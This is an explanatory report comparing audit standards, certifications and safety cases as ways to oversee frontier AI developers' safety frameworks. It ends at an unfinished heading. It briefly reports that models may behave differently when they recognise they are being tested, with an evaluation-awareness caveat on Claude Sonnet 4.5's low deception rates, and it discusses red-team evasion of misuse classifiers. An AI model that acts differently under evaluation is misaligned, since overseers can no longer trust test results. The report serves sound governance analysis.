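# Existing Assurance Regimes and Dedicated AI Laws as Ways to Govern Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

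## Frontier safety frameworks, assurance, and the two positions

A frontier safety framework is a written policy in which a developer of the most capable AI models states which model abilities it would treat as dangerous, how it will test for them, and which safeguards it will add if it finds them. The frameworks mostly cover catastrophic dangers, such as help with building biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or AI systems that escape human control. METR, a research group that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework that September. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of the documents.

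The companies wrote these policies voluntarily, and legislators then built on them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act as laws that used the frameworks as a foundation. But someone still has to check whether a company follows its policy, and whether the policy would keep people safe if followed. Accountants, security auditors, nuclear engineers and bank supervisors have long dealt with similar questions in other industries, and one camp wants to apply their methods to frontier AI. Another camp thinks those methods will fail here without laws written specifically for AI.

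### What a framework contains

Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. The rest of the framework follows from these thresholds and consists of tests for whether a model has reached one, safeguards to apply if it has, and internal rules on who decides.

METR's comparison lists nine common elements, which the twelve companies have adopted unevenly. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. Nine companies set capability thresholds, nine state when they would halt a release, and eight state when they would halt development. Only seven commit to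 tests that try to bring out a model's full capabilities, and weaker tests can make a dangerous model look safe. Most developers describe their thresholds in words rather than scores. For example, OpenAI's lower threshold for biology depends on whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer.

Anthropic's policy shows how the parts fit together. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. For these models Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers (AI models that screen requests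 and answers), access controls for trusted users who may bypass the classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security controls. The policy also makes a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry. Under it, a developer should make a strong argument that neither its individual users nor anyone who steals the weights becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation but does not guarantee it.

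The company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report, then its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

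### Assurance under ISAE 3000

Auditors use "assurance" to mean an independent party's stated conclusion, based on evidence and set criteria, that other people can rely on. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues the general standard for it, ISAE 3000. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025), practitioners will continue to use ISAE 3000 for subjects other than past financial statements and sustainability. That scope does not exclude an AI developer's safety practices.

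The standard, whose full text appears in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), distinguishes five roles. Suppose a developer hires a firm to check how it tests and safeguards its models. The developer is the responsible party because it answers for what is being examined. The measurer or evaluator, probably the developer's own safety staff, compares what is being examined with the criteria. The engaging party, which commissions the work, is again the developer. The practitioner is the outside firm, which gathers evidence and signs the conclusion. The intended users are the people who will rely on the result, such as the board, customers, governments and the public. An engagement needs at least three parties (the responsible party, the practitioner and the users), so a developer can properly hold three of the five roles at once.

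Auditors call this kind of engagement an attestation engagement because the practitioner checks a measurement that someone else made. In a direct engagement, the practitioner also makes the measurement.

The underlying subject matter is what is being assessed, for instance the monitoring of AI models that staff use inside the company. The practitioner usually gives a conclusion on a statement about it, which the standard calls subject matter information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, shows what such a statement might look like for a frontier developer. Its argument about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, rests on numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A practitioner could look for the evidence behind each claim, but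 would need a benchmark to check whether the expected harm is "low".

Auditors call that benchmark the criteria. A practitioner may accept only suitable criteria, meaning ones that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliable here means that different practitioners who apply the same criteria in similar circumstances should reach reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. If a law prescribes the criteria, or a recognised expert body has issued them through a transparent process, the practitioner may normally presume that they are suitable. If someone devised the criteria for a single engagement, the practitioner cannot presume this and has to examine them first.

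Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and before taking the job, the practitioner must expect to be able to obtain it. A practitioner who believes that the client's restrictions will make a conclusion impossible must decline the engagement, unless the law requires them to accept it. The standard also warns that evidence about the future tends to be less objective than evidence about the past. This matters for frontier AI because so many claims concern models not yet in wide use.

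The practitioner gives a conclusion at one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion, roughly "the developer followed its testing procedure in all material respects". The practitioner has to study the design of the relevant internal controls (the company's procedures for making sure that staff follow its rules), confirm by more than interviews that the controls exist, and test whether they work wherever the conclusion depends on them. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk of error, and reports that nothing came to light to suggest the developer failed to follow its procedure in any material respect. If something suspicious turns up, the practitioner must pursue it. Even reasonable assurance is less than certainty, because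 practitioners test samples and use judgment. They do not ordinarily put a number on either level.

Limited assurance offers an easier way to start with a field as unsettled as AI, but only up to a point. Criteria that are too vague for reasonable assurance are also too vague for limited assurance, and a practitioner who cannot get enough evidence for reasonable assurance is not allowed to switch to limited assurance for that reason.

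### Compliance and adequacy

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. In a compliance review, an outside party assesses whether a company adheres to its own framework. In an adequacy review, the assessor examines whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. The case for compliance reviews starts from the fact that the staff who implement a framework know whether the company follows it, while customers and governments mostly do not, and neither do many of the company's own directors and employees.

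Anthropic's first year under its policy shows how complying with a framework differs from having an adequate one. In October 2024 the company reported several lapses, including finishing its latest round of evaluations three days after the required three-month interval ended, as Anthropic (2026) records in its notes on past versions. A compliance reviewer could have caught this by checking the dates. The company then extended the interval to six months, arguing that hurried tests are worse tests, and it may well have been right. After that change, a reviewer would count a five-month gap as full compliance, though it would have clearly breached the old text. Whether six months is too long for models that improve this quickly is a question of adequacy, which a reviewer cannot answer from the policy.

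The two jobs also draw their criteria from different sources. A compliance reviewer can take them from the framework itself. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to do this: use the text as it stands, translate it into a list of controls and check each one, or translate it into processes and grade how mature each process is. An adequacy reviewer needs criteria from outside the framework that settle how much risk is acceptable and how much evidence is enough to show that the risk stays below that level.

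In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic separates the two kinds of scrutiny. About once a year, it will commission a third party to check its main procedural commitments, a review it says will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It also aims to have outside experts comment publicly on its Risk Reports, including on the strength of the reasoning and any key claims they disagree with. This comes closer to an adequacy review, though the experts judge a particular report and not the policy as a whole. Anthropic commits to a full external review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a report covers a model that the company judges to have crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that matters to the risk.

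The value of a clean compliance result depends on how much the developer promised. According to GovAI, earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Since version 3.0, of February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, on the argument that a company that pauses alone may leave the field to less careful ones. A reviewer could therefore find that Anthropic had complied with its policy even if it fell short of the industry-wide recommendations, except in a few scenarios listed in an appendix.

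### Two positions, and one between them

The first position starts from the idea that assurance applies generally. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026), written for the AI audit firm BABL AI, states this position most clearly. Brown is writing about AI systems of all sorts, including hiring algorithms, so the fourth premise below extends the argument to frontier developers.

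1. Assurance has the same structure whatever the subject: someone makes a claim, and an independent practitioner tests it with evidence against criteria.
2. The accounting profession already has rules for that structure, covering independence, evidence, quality management inside audit firms and the form of the report.
3. Practitioners have stretched those rules to new subjects before, among them environmental performance and cybersecurity.
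4. A developer's safety framework, together with what the developer claims about it, is one more such subject.
5. What remains is therefore to fill in the criteria, and nobody needs to rebuild the profession around them.

Brown acknowledges that filling in the details will not be easy. An AI model can give different answers to the same question, so practitioners will need guidance on how many outputs to sample. Few people have both the auditing skills and the technical knowledge. Brown's firm has an interest in the outcome and has lobbied for ISAE 3000 in European rules, but that is no reason to think the argument is wrong.

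The second position starts from power.

1. An assessor's conclusion is worth only as much as the criteria behind it, the evidence the assessor could see, and the action that follows a bad finding.
2. Under a voluntary framework the developer writes the criteria, decides when a model has met them, and can rewrite them.
3. The developer also decides what the assessor may see and publish.
4. The developer decides whether a bad finding delays anything.
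5. A professional standard binds the practitioner, who can refuse the job or resign, but gives nobody authority over the developer.
6. Only a law can therefore supply what is missing: duties the developer cannot drop, a right of access for auditors, and thresholds that someone outside the company sets.

Events in 2026 support at least the second premise. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July, clarifying one capability threshold and revising another. On 10 November it announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a company document dated one day earlier had described its newest released model as not meeting the threshold, and that both statements can be true. OpenAI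 began rewriting its framework after a model named Astra neared the critical threshold for cyberattack abilities, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Two weeks after that report, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold and required stronger safeguards. Neither announcement looks like an attempt to avoid a safeguard, and if anything, both companies made the less convenient decision. The second position, however, requires only that the decision was up to the companies.

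The other premises also have support. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. As for consequences, in the most minimal review that Homewood and colleagues outline, the company acknowledges that the review took place but does not delay anything.

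Much of the disagreement between the two camps is over whether usable criteria or authority over the developer is scarce. Someone who thinks both are scarce can take a middle position and support a law that requires an assurance engagement but takes its method from existing practice. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text of ISAE 3000 allows for this, since it says a law may prescribe the criteria, appoint the practitioner, grant access to records, and require a report to a minister or the public if the client tries to limit the work. A law can also exercise only some authority over developers. SB 53 requires large developers to follow a published framework but lets them define its thresholds.

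The EU has already combined a dedicated law with an existing assurance standard in another industry. Its Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, and the European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. According to Brown, auditors handled procedural matters well, such as whether a platform had a risk management process and followed its stated policies. They struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because there were few criteria for this and each audit firm had to devise its own from the wording of the law.

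## Security audits and certificates

The auditors who examined online platforms for the EU had few criteria for how algorithms behave, but information security auditors have criteria that have been in use for years. Most large technology companies, and frontier developers too, already pay someone to apply them. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer their business customers SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, which concern information security. Anthropic also announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Safety frameworks depend heavily on security, above all the protection of model weights, so the case for existing assurance ought to be easiest to make here.

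### How a SOC 2 examination works

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, runs the System and Organization Controls (SOC) scheme, which dates from 2011. Only a licensed accountant may sign a SOC report. Customers of a cloud provider or a payroll processor use SOC 2 reports to find out how well the company looks after their data. Many people call these reports certificates, but Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, objects to the word in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. She explains that a SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion and gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements.

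Management first describes the system, including its scope and the company's promises to customers. It also picks which of the AICPA's trust services criteria apply. The criteria fall into five groups (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), and a report may cover any combination of them.

For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, which customers value more, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. The auditor draws samples from the whole period, inspects records and settings, watches staff at work, and sometimes repeats a procedure to see if it gives the same result.

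A Type 2 report lists each control, how it was tested and the result. If a control failed in a sample, the auditor records an exception, and management can add a reply. The auditor then decides whether the exceptions are serious enough to affect the overall opinion. If they are not, the company still receives an unqualified opinion, which is the best outcome. A customer who reads only the opinion can therefore miss the exceptions.

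The auditor judges, against the chosen criteria, whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company met its own commitments and system requirements. This includes assessing whether the controls are well designed, as well as whether staff follow them. If a company promises that only authorised engineers can open a file, but all its staff share one password, the auditor should find the design unsuitable even if everyone follows the procedure. The auditor does not assess whether the company should have promised more.

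### ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001

ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for a security management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage security. The organisation defines the scope, assesses its own security risks, and decides which to reduce and which to accept. It then records which of the 93 controls in the standard's annex it uses and why it left out the rest. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. It also requires the organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society.

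A certification body audits the company in two stages. It first reviews documents and design, then checks whether the management system works in practice, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. A national accreditation body checks the certifiers. This arrangement is still new for AI. The US accreditation body, ANAB, approved its first ISO 42001 certifier in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba.

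Brown points out that an ISO 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system and does not show how an AI system behaves. A company with excellent governance documents can still deploy a hiring model that gives biased results. In principle, a frontier developer could keep its certificate while its newest model gave novices dangerous help with a pathogen, as long as the company had assessed the risk, assigned responsibility and followed its own process.

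### Which parts of a framework they fit

The table shows how far a security auditor could get with the main parts of a safety framework.

| Part of the framework | What the auditor can test | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Approvals, removal of leavers, access logs | Whether the controls would stop a well-funded thief |
| Changes to safeguards | Whether staff tested and approved a new classifier before release | Whether the classifier blocks enough dangerous requests |
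| Incident response | Whether staff recorded, escalated and closed incidents on time | Whether serious incidents went unnoticed |
| Capability tests | Whether staff ran the tests on schedule and kept the results | Whether the tests brought out the model's full abilities |
| Capability thresholds | Whether the right person approved them | Whether they are in the right place |

The first three rows concern access, change management and incident handling, which the SOC 2 security criteria already cover. The fourth normally falls outside a SOC 2 report, but the AICPA lets companies add criteria to an examination. A developer could therefore turn the procedural promises in its framework into a list of controls, as Homewood and colleagues suggest for compliance reviews, and have the same auditor test them.

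More testing would not help with the last row. Setting a capability threshold requires judging how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and neither the trust services criteria nor the ISO standards contain an answer. An auditor can check that the company carried out a risk assessment and that the right people signed it, but the company could pass both checks and still set the threshold far too high.

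### An example with model weights

Suppose a developer promises that only staff who need a model's weights for their work can read them. A manager must approve each person's access in advance, the security team reviews the list of users every quarter, and staff who leave lose access within a day.

The auditor would first find out where the company keeps the weights, including backups and copies at cloud providers. The auditor would then get a list of every grant of access during the period, taken directly from the access system, and check that the list is complete. If there were 300 grants, the auditor might sample 25 and check that each was approved before access began and that the person's job required it. The auditor would also compare the personnel department's list of leavers with the accounts that still work, and look at one or two quarterly reviews to see if the team removed access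 for the people it flagged. The auditor would also need to inspect the storage settings, because approvals do little to protect the weights if people can reach the files another way.

If everything passes and the company receives an unqualified opinion, a customer has good reason to believe that the procedure existed and that staff generally followed it. But the sample could easily have missed a few lapses. If 3 of the 300 grants lacked proper approval, a random sample of 25 would miss all three about 77% of the time. If 15 were improper, it would still miss all of them about 26% of the time. This is tolerable for most business data, where one wrongly authorised clerk rarely causes a disaster, but with model weights, one improper grant could be enough for an irreversible theft.

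The opinion would not rule out several larger dangers either. An engineer with legitimate access could copy the weights while every control in the example worked as intended. A foreign intelligence service could break in through a software flaw that the company did not know about. An auditor might notice that the company had no defence against either danger, but could report an exception only if the company's commitments or the chosen criteria required such a defence.

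A SOC 2 audit might not cover the model weights, because SOC 2 was designed around customers' data and the weights belong to the developer. Management could describe the service that customers use and leave out the research cluster where staff train and store the next model. It would have to describe that boundary honestly, but few people would see the description. SOC 2 reports go only to specified parties who know enough about the system and the service, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. That works for a bank choosing a cloud provider but is less useful to the public, who would bear much of the harm from a stolen model and have no contract with the developer.

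### The AICPA's offering for AI agents

In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells insurance for AI agents (AI systems that act through software tools). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, the startup's own standard, and includes new technical tests every quarter (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

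According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC-1 dates from 2025 and has more than 50 controls in six areas. AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate, while an accredited audit firm collects the other evidence and writes the report. Schellman, the first accredited firm, says the tests involve thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, illustrates the method with an agent that might pay out an unauthorised refund. The company would show the assessor the settings that limit the agent to approved tools, the caps on transactions and the records of each tool call. The company might also require a person to approve sensitive actions. A tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its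 remit. This is an advance on SOC 2 because someone attacks the AI system and sees what it does.

It is still not an assessment of a frontier safety framework. AIUC stresses that assessing the underlying model alone cannot show whether a company controls its deployed agent properly. Conversely, a customer service agent may refuse every improper refund, but this shows little about whether the model behind it could help someone design a virus.

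AIUC-1 does include controls against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. But according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, companies must "implement or document" these guardrails, and Zeltser notes that documentation alone can be enough for some controls of this kind. Certification can take as little as five to ten weeks if an organisation already has AI governance in place. KPMG lists Fin, Harvey, Cursor, Lovable and itself among the certificate holders, none of which is among the twelve companies that METR found to have published frontier safety frameworks. AIUC also writes the standard, does the testing and sells the insurance, a conflict of interest that Zeltser considers its most important structural problem.

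AIUC's submission proposes that certain events should trigger a targeted reassessment, regardless of the regular schedule. These events include a new model version, new tools, changed safety settings, a serious near miss and a newly identified capability. This rule would suit frontier developers well, and they could adopt it for their safety frameworks before anyone settles where the thresholds belong.

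The AICPA is revising SOC 2 as well. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that it has proposed new trust services criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that it has also proposed new criteria for management's description of the system. People who want auditors to treat model weights as a separate subject could ask the AICPA for this now.

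### Narrow scope, late findings and copied reports

All three schemes let the company choose much of what the assessor will examine. Under SOC 2, management selects the system and the groups of criteria, and under the ISO standards it sets the boundary of the management system. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company decides what counts as one and which one to certify. This freedom makes sense because a payroll processor and a hospital database need different examinations. But a frontier developer could use it to obtain a clean report on its commercial service while excluding its most capable unreleased model.

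Timing is another problem. An audit covering a full year can find a lapse that a snapshot might miss, but customers may not hear about a lapse in the second month until the following year. Frontier developers change their models and rules much faster than that. Anthropic revised its policy so often in 2026 that an auditor would have to work out which version applied to each sample. By the time the report was ready, the model it covered might no longer be the company's most capable.

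The reports can also be worthless. In 2026 an anonymous whistleblower, DeepDelver, accused Delve, a startup that sells compliance software, of helping hundreds of companies obtain SOC 2 reports without real audits. DeepDelver's original post, *Delve*, linked to a leaked spreadsheet and leaked reports, and alleged that Delve hosted public pages listing security measures its customers had never put in place. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), DeepDelver also claimed that audit conclusions were generated before the test periods ended, and that reports marked controls as effective without evidence for access reviews, logging or incident response tests. The website Development Corporate says 99.8% of 494 reports contained identical boilerplate, some of it with the same grammatical errors.

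Delve denies the accusations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that Delve does not issue reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and sign the opinions. It also says that overlapping text is normal because companies use standard sets of controls, and that what DeepDelver called pre-filled evidence was templates for customers to edit.

Delve's point about overlap is partly reasonable, since two honest reports on similar startups will share a lot of language. Delve does not directly address the claim that conclusions existed before the test periods ended, but it says it gives customers a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls. That could be harmless if the draft contains only the system description, which is management's job to write, but it would be damning if the draft already contained test results. The accuser is anonymous and Delve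 disputes the story, so the case remains unproven.

The wider problem exists whether or not Delve is guilty. Pawlicki says the biggest concern in the market is that software vendors allegedly promise clean opinions and draft boilerplate reports, which an accountant then signs without doing the work. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms' reports are identical apart from the client's logo. Both have a stake in expensive, careful audits, and Schellman competes with the cheap firms. Still, the AICPA has little to gain from exaggerating the faults of its own product.

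### Accreditation and peer review

Accountants reply that their profession already has ways to catch such failures. Those who sign SOC 2 reports must hold a licence and follow rules on independence and evidence. Their firms must also enrol in peer review, in which outside accountants inspect a sample of their work. Pawlicki says that signing fraudulent reports without a licence or without enrolling in peer review breaks state law. For ISO certificates, an accreditation body can suspend a certifier that does poor work, but unaccredited firms also sell certificates, and customers have to know which firms are accredited.

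The AICPA tightened peer review in 2026. In May it warned reviewers that checking one SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal the problem, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. A reviewer who sees implausibly short timelines or other warning signs will now probably compare several files, often about five, from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across clients, the reviewer will probably find that the work breaches professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality procedures or let an outsider review its completed engagements. Specialists also recheck some of the peer reviewers' conclusions.

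Peer review seems well designed to detect copied reports, but it can be slow. *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, by the security company Lema AI, notes that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols or should have enrolled. Until then, enrolment shows only that the firm has joined the programme. Marketing for some vendors' referral networks refers to thousands of SOC 2 reports a year, so a bad firm could issue many unreliable reports before anyone checked its work.

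Copied reports are probably less of a problem for frontier developers than for startups, because frontier developers can afford experienced auditors and their largest customers employ people who read the reports closely. Scope is a more serious problem for them, and peer review does little about it. An auditor might test the commercial service carefully but never look at the research cluster, because management had left it out of the description. As long as the report stated that boundary clearly, a peer reviewer would have no reason to fault the work.

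## Safety cases from safety engineering

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a whole installation is safe enough to run. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms must make one, and a regulator can reject it. This is broader than a security audit, which can check whether the right person approved a capability threshold but not whether the threshold is set at the right level. A frontier developer writing a safety case would have to argue that its safety measures are adequate.

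### How a safety case works

The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Google DeepMind uses the same definition in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method's formal introduction in the British nuclear industry to 1965. Offshore regulations followed in 1992, four years after the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people.

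Safety engineers first identify hazards, meaning potential sources of harm. They estimate how likely each hazard is to hurt someone and how severe the harm would be. They remove the hazard if they can, and otherwise make the harm less likely or less severe. Some risk usually remains, and a designated risk owner must accept it or pay for further reductions.

The safety case then connects this work to a single top claim, for instance that the risk from fire on a platform is tolerably low. This claim rests on sub-claims that gas leaks are rare, detectors register them, valves cut off the gas in time, and the crew can reach a refuge. Each sub-claim needs evidence, such as test and maintenance records for the valves. A regulator can challenge any part of the argument, perhaps because the engineers tested new valves and the platform has old ones, or because they overlooked a hazard.

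British regulation mostly requires operators to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable". They must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive also uses rough limits for the yearly risk of death that an industrial hazard imposes on a member of the public. It treats 1 in 10,000 as about the most the risk should be, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

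An offshore operator may not run an installation in British waters until the regulator has accepted its safety case. A nuclear operator needs a site licence, and the regulator can also withhold consent at later stages. Train operators once needed accepted safety cases and now need safety certificates.

### An example with biological weapons

A developer can argue in two ways that its model gives no meaningful help towards a biological weapon. An inability case rests on tests showing that the model lacks the necessary knowledge or skill. If the model has both, the developer must argue that its safeguards keep the risk low. The strongest models probably need this second argument. Anthropic conceded in its August Risk Report that its models may significantly help relevant attackers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

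Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out such an argument for a hypothetical developer. Applied to biological weapons, it looks roughly like this:

1. **Top claim:** with its safeguards, the assistant does not raise the expected harm from biological attacks above a threshold T.
2. The assistant could raise that harm only by helping novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.
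3. The safeguard tests do not exaggerate how hard the safeguards are to evade. This requires test requests that resemble those of real attackers, a red team (people paid to attack the system) at least as capable as the novices, and a model that behaves the same in tests as in use.
4. The calculation that turns test results into a risk estimate errs on the side of caution.
5. If the estimate rises towards T, the developer corrects the problem within a month, before the risk crosses T.
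6. The safeguards stay in place and keep working.

To support the third claim, each member of the red team tries to get the model to fulfil a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many succeed after how many hours. Experts then estimate how long a novice would need to build a weapon without the assistant, and how many novices would persist for that long. An assistant without safeguards would shorten the work, but evading safeguards adds some of that time back. The developer uses the resulting times to calculate how many attempts would probably succeed and how much harm they would do. That harm, minus the harm expected if the assistant did not exist, has to be below T.

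The third claim looks weakest. A developer can measure the red team's hours accurately, but it cannot sample future attackers and may not know whether the model recognises that it is being tested. The fourth claim is not much stronger, because it relies on experts' guesses about people who have not yet attempted an attack.

The sixth claim was the first to fail in practice. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors generated some 133 million exchanges there. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and staff read the 62 high-risk ones that did not come from its own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning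 misuse. But Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February report, and it has since changed its rating for that period from "very low" to "low".

This was a fairly ordinary control failure. An auditor using the methods of a SOC 2 examination might have found it by listing every route to the model and checking that the filter was on, if management had put the contractor platforms in scope. The two methods therefore work well together. Engineers can use a safety case to find out which controls matter, and auditors can check that those controls work.

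### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a developer wants to show that its safeguards fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly set this chance at 5% and solve for *p* to find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* trials without a failure. The answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 300 trials without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 100. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 trials in total if one failure occurs.

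Even that rate may not be low enough against a persistent attacker. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have almost a 10% chance of at least one success. With 10,000 attempts, the chance would be about 63%.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), which engineers can use as a scale for comparison. The failure bands below come from itemis, a software company, and the numbers of trials and hours follow from the 3/*n* rule.

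| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Clean trials to show the upper limit | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours to show the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
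| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

The per-demand figures apply to functions a system rarely needs, such as an emergency shutdown. According to course notes from the University of Edinburgh, a demand should move the system into a safe state. A refusal works similarly, with the dangerous request as the demand and the refusal as the safe state. By that analogy, 30,000 trials without a failure would be just enough to support the failure rate required for the highest level.

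However, they would not earn a SIL 4 rating. As itemis explains, the numbers apply to random hardware failures, such as a part wearing out. It is hard to assign meaningful probabilities to faults in software or in the specification, so the standard also sets requirements for how engineers develop the system. A phrase that gets past a model's filter is much more like a software fault than a worn part, because once one person finds it, everyone can use it.

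### Where the assumptions strain

The 3/*n* rule assumes independent trials, but a test team can easily produce thousands of near-copies of the same test. Suppose it tries 30 dangerous requests in 1,000 phrasings each. If the correlation between results for the same request is only 0.1, a standard correction from survey statistics reduces those 30,000 trials to the equivalent of about 300 independent ones. The team could then claim a failure rate below about 1 in 100, instead of 1 in 10,000.

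Representative trials are even harder to get. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether models say they are AI when users ask. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. The institute concluded that narrow sets of synthetic questions give a misleading picture. The study did not cover dangerous requests, but there is little reason to expect responses to them to be less sensitive to wording.

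AI safeguards face attackers who read about each other's successes and try again, a problem that does not arise with a valve. Clymer and colleagues therefore measure how long it takes to evade the safeguards, instead of counting trials without a failure, and continue testing after release. Their hypothetical developer pays for reports of new attacks, buys some on black markets, and updates its filters every 24 hours. This seems better than a one-off count, though it still assumes that the developer hears about an attack before someone uses it.

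There is also no base rate for the worst outcomes. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks because they have records of many valves, but there are no comparable records of novices using AI to attempt biological attacks, so experts have to estimate many of the numbers in the uplift calculation. Feakins and colleagues add that if a failure could be existential, its severity would appear to be infinite, and even a tiny probability would make the risk unacceptable. They think the "reasonably practicable" test eases this problem. It probably does help a regulator who must reach a decision, but someone still has to judge what cost would be disproportionate to preventing a catastrophe.

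Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own audits, and advises caution with their failure rates because its researchers deliberately search for interesting failures.

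### How models change with the apparent user

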